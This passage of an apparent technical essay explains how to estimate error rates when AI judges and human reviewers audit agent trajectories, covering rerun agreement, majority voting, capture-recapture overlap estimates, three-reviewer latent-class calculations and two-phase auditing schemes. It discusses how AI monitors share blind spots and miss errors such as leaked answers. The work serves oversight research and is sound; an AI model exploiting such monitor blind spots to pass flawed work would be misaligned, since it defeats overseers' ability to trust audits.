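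Running one model several times is easier than finding a second reviewer, but its readings are likely to be more alike than those of two different reviewers. When Mohl and colleagues reran the GPT-5.4 scanner for leaked answers, the two runs had an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-5.4's agreement with Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools was only 0.18. The two scores are for different flaws, and Mohl and colleagues did not test reruns rigorously. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kamoi and colleagues in which sampling a model's judgement repeatedly did not help it detect errors in other models' responses.

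The auditor also has to decide how to combine the runs. Ameur and colleagues show that a majority vote among three or more repeated judgements makes the judge more accurate on the types of trajectory it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model catches a subtle error 30% of the time, and its runs are independent for that error. A majority of three runs then catches the error only 22% of the time, while counting a flag from any of the three catches it 66% of the time.

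Different judges can also miss the same errors. Ameur and colleagues report dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 among three judges of web agents, even for trajectories with the same outcome and similar length. Two of the judges shared an underlying model. The figures come from an earlier analysis that the researchers did not rerun, and they cover the judges' verdicts in general rather than only missed errors.

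### Agreement can hide misses

A common way to use two AI reviewers is to send a trajectory to a person only when the reviewers disagree. This would have saved a lot of reading on the development set for leaked answers, where the two scanners gave the same verdict on 266 of 298 trajectories. The human grades matched 94% of those shared verdicts, so agreement looks like a good sign that a verdict is correct.

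But people had marked violations in 24 of those 266 trajectories, and both scanners missed 12 of them. Only eight were in the 32 trajectories on which the scanners disagreed, so someone who read all 32 would have found at most eight of the 20 violations that at least one scanner missed.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that analyses long agent runs. It can use several judge models and have another model recheck labels when confidence or agreement is low. The software also adds random spot-checks, which are necessary for finding errors that all the judges passed with confidence. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between judges helps assess a label's reliability but doesn't establish that the label is correct. Establishing correctness requires comparing the label with a ground truth, usually an expert's judgement.

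### Estimating misses from the overlap

Two reviewers who read the same trajectories can estimate their miss rates without planting any errors. The errors that one reviewer finds serve as a test for the other, much as planted errors do in Mills's method. Biologists count fish in the same way, by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. If all flags are correct and misses are independent, the estimated number of errors is

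errors found by one × errors found by the other / errors found by both

Two people reviewed the coffee-ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues. The first found defects in 15 conversations and the second in 9, and 8 of these were the same. This gives an estimate of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 faulty conversations in total. The two people found 16 between them, so by this estimate they both missed only about one. The first person caught 8 of the 9 that the second found, a sensitivity of 89%. The second caught 8 of the first person's 15, or 53%.

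These estimates are rough, with exact intervals from 52% to nearly 100% for the first person and from 27% to 79% for the second. The flags may not all have been correct, either. Zhang and colleagues report that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed, but they don't explain the eighth. If it was a false alarm, the estimated total drops to 15 or 16, depending on who raised it.

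The two people still agreed on 90% of the 80 conversations, mostly because they both passed 64 of them.

#### What shared misses do to the estimate

Shared misses make the estimated total too low and the estimated sensitivities too high, because each reviewer is tested only on errors that the other found, and these are easier to find than average.

Suppose there are 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and two reviewers each miss 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer finds about 50 errors, including 41 that the other also finds. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or 61 errors in total, and a sensitivity of 82%, but there are actually 100 errors and the true sensitivity is 50%. An auditor who believed the 82% would read 72 trajectories instead of the 119 needed to rule out an error rate of 5%, and would have a 16% chance of finding no errors if the rate were 5%.

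The counts from the ordering agent would also be the same if there were 13 more faulty conversations whose defects neither reviewer could recognise. There would then be 30 faulty conversations instead of 17, and the two reviewers' sensitivities would be only 50% and 30%.

If the reviewers have complementary blind spots, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose 100 errors are split evenly between obvious and subtle. If one reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and the other does the reverse, each finds 50, but they have only nine in common. The estimated total is then 278. The auditor therefore reads too much, which is safer than reading too little.

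The auditor can check for shared misses by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss. If each reviewer misses 30% of the planted errors and their misses are independent, about 9% should be missed by both. If 20% are missed by both, the overlap estimate probably also understates how many natural errors both reviewers missed.

### Three or more reviewers

The overlap formula for two reviewers works only if someone checks whether the flags are correct. Without that check, there are five unknowns: the error rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The auditor can observe the shares of trajectories flagged by both reviewers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. These four shares add up to 100%, so only three are independent, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

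Three reviewers produce eight possible combinations of verdicts, which give seven independent facts for seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues give three conditions for this to be enough: the reviewers' verdicts must be independent given the type of trajectory and whether it is faulty, every reviewer must do better than chance, and each type must include both faulty and sound trajectories.

Suppose that 10% of trajectories are faulty and that three reviewers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Each reviewer flags 17% of trajectories. If their flags were unrelated, any two reviewers would both flag the same trajectory 2.9% of the time. The actual rate is 7.3%, because they respond to the same faulty trajectories. The difference, 0.044, is the covariance of their flags.

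If *J* is a reviewer's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the covariance for two reviewers is

*c*₁₂ = *p*(1 − *p*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

The auditor also needs a similar quantity for all three reviewers. For each trajectory, take each reviewer's verdict (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass), subtract that reviewer's flag rate, and multiply the three results. The average over all trajectories, *T*, equals

*T* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂ × *J*₃

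Dividing *T*² by *c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ × *c*₂₃ removes all three values of *J*. If *R* is the result, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 / (*R* + 4)

In the example, *T* is 0.0247 and *R* is 7.11, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09. The error rate is therefore 10% or 90%, and because *T* is positive, it is 10%. The auditor can then calculate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.

The calculation uses all seven facts, so none are left to test independence. A fourth reviewer gives 15 facts for nine unknowns, which is enough to test it. Three reviewers are also enough if somebody checks every flag, because then only the error rate and the three sensitivities are unknown.

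Even a large panel can pass such a test and still be wrong. If 10% of trajectories are faulty, and half of the faulty ones contain errors that no reviewer can recognise, the verdicts on that half will look like verdicts on sound trajectories. The panel's estimate of the error rate will then be 5%, and its estimates of the reviewers' sensitivities will be twice the true values.

Ameur and colleagues suggest reporting a range of results that allows for a stated amount of dependence. In one simulated example, the true success rate was 52.5%, and the calculation that assumed independence gave 50.2%. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. That range includes the true rate but is too wide for most purposes. The size of the allowance also can't be determined from the three judges' verdicts, so it has to come from another source, such as human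 labels.

They prefer to have people read a random sample of the trajectories. As dependence between the simulated judges increased, the average error of the estimate without human labels grew from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. With human labels for a random 10%, the error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points.

### Auditors who check other auditors

*A two‐phase sampling scheme with applications to auditing* (Barnett, Haworth and Smith, 2001) describes a similar arrangement in financial auditing. A client's internal auditors may test a large random sample of transactions and give the results to Britain's National Audit Office. The office then retests some of those transactions and combines both sets of results to estimate the error rate.

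A group at Tilburg University worked out the statistics for several versions of this problem. *Repeated audit controls* (Moors, van der Genugten and Strijbosch, 2000) assumes that the first auditor can miss errors but never raises false alarms. *Double Checking for Two Error Types* (Raats and Moors, 2000) adds false alarms and shows how to calculate an estimate and an interval. In both papers, a second auditor who never makes mistakes rechecks part of the first auditor's sample. *Double checking auditors* (Raats and Moors, 2003) takes a Bayesian approach.

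Suppose a reviewer with 80% sensitivity reads 1,000 trajectories, somebody checks the flags, and an infallible expert rereads a random 200 of the 1,000. If *n* is the larger sample and *n*₂ the smaller one, the variance of the best combined estimate is approximately

*p*(1 − *p*) × ((1 − *K*)/*n*₂ + *K*/*n*), where *K* = *s*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *ps*)

*K* measures how closely the reviewer's confirmed findings match the actual errors, from 0 for a reviewer who finds nothing to 1 for a perfect one. With a true error rate of 10%, the expert's 200 readings alone would give a margin of 4.2 percentage points. Adding the reviewer's results reduces it to 2.5 points. Without those results, the expert would have to read about 535 trajectories to get the same margin. If the reviewer's sensitivity is 50%, the margin is 3.3 points.

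In this method, the expert's verdict replaces the reviewer's wherever both have read the same trajectory, so the expert has to be right, but the misses don't have to be independent.

Random selection is good enough for most purposes. Ameur and colleagues simulated concentrating human reading on the trajectories whose outcomes were hardest to predict, and even the ideal version would have reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with random selection.

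An auditor could also arrange reviewers in a longer chain. *A General Model for Repeated Audit Controls Using Monotone Subsampling* (Raats, van der Genugten and Moors) allows any number of fallible auditors, each of whom checks fewer items than the one before. For agent trajectories, a scanner might read all of them, a generalist a few hundred, and a specialist a few dozen.

The size of an error is harder to estimate than its frequency. *A Mixed Model for Double Checking Fallible Auditors*, by Raats, Moors and van der Genugten, extends the double check to records that are mostly correct but can be wrong by many different amounts. Barnett and colleagues found no single best way to estimate the total monetary error, and compared three methods by simulation. An auditor of the invoice agent would have the same difficulty estimating how much the customers had been overcharged.

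An auditor learns little about the reviewer from these methods when nobody finds an error. Suppose a reviewer passes 119 trajectories, and an infallible expert rereads 59 of them and also finds nothing. If the auditor knows that the reviewer's sensitivity is 50%, the two results rule out error rates above 3.3%. If the expert had instead read 59 trajectories the reviewer hadn't seen, the limit would be 2.5%. But if the auditor doesn't know the reviewer's sensitivity, it could be zero, so the limit is 5%, the same as from the expert's 59 readings alone.
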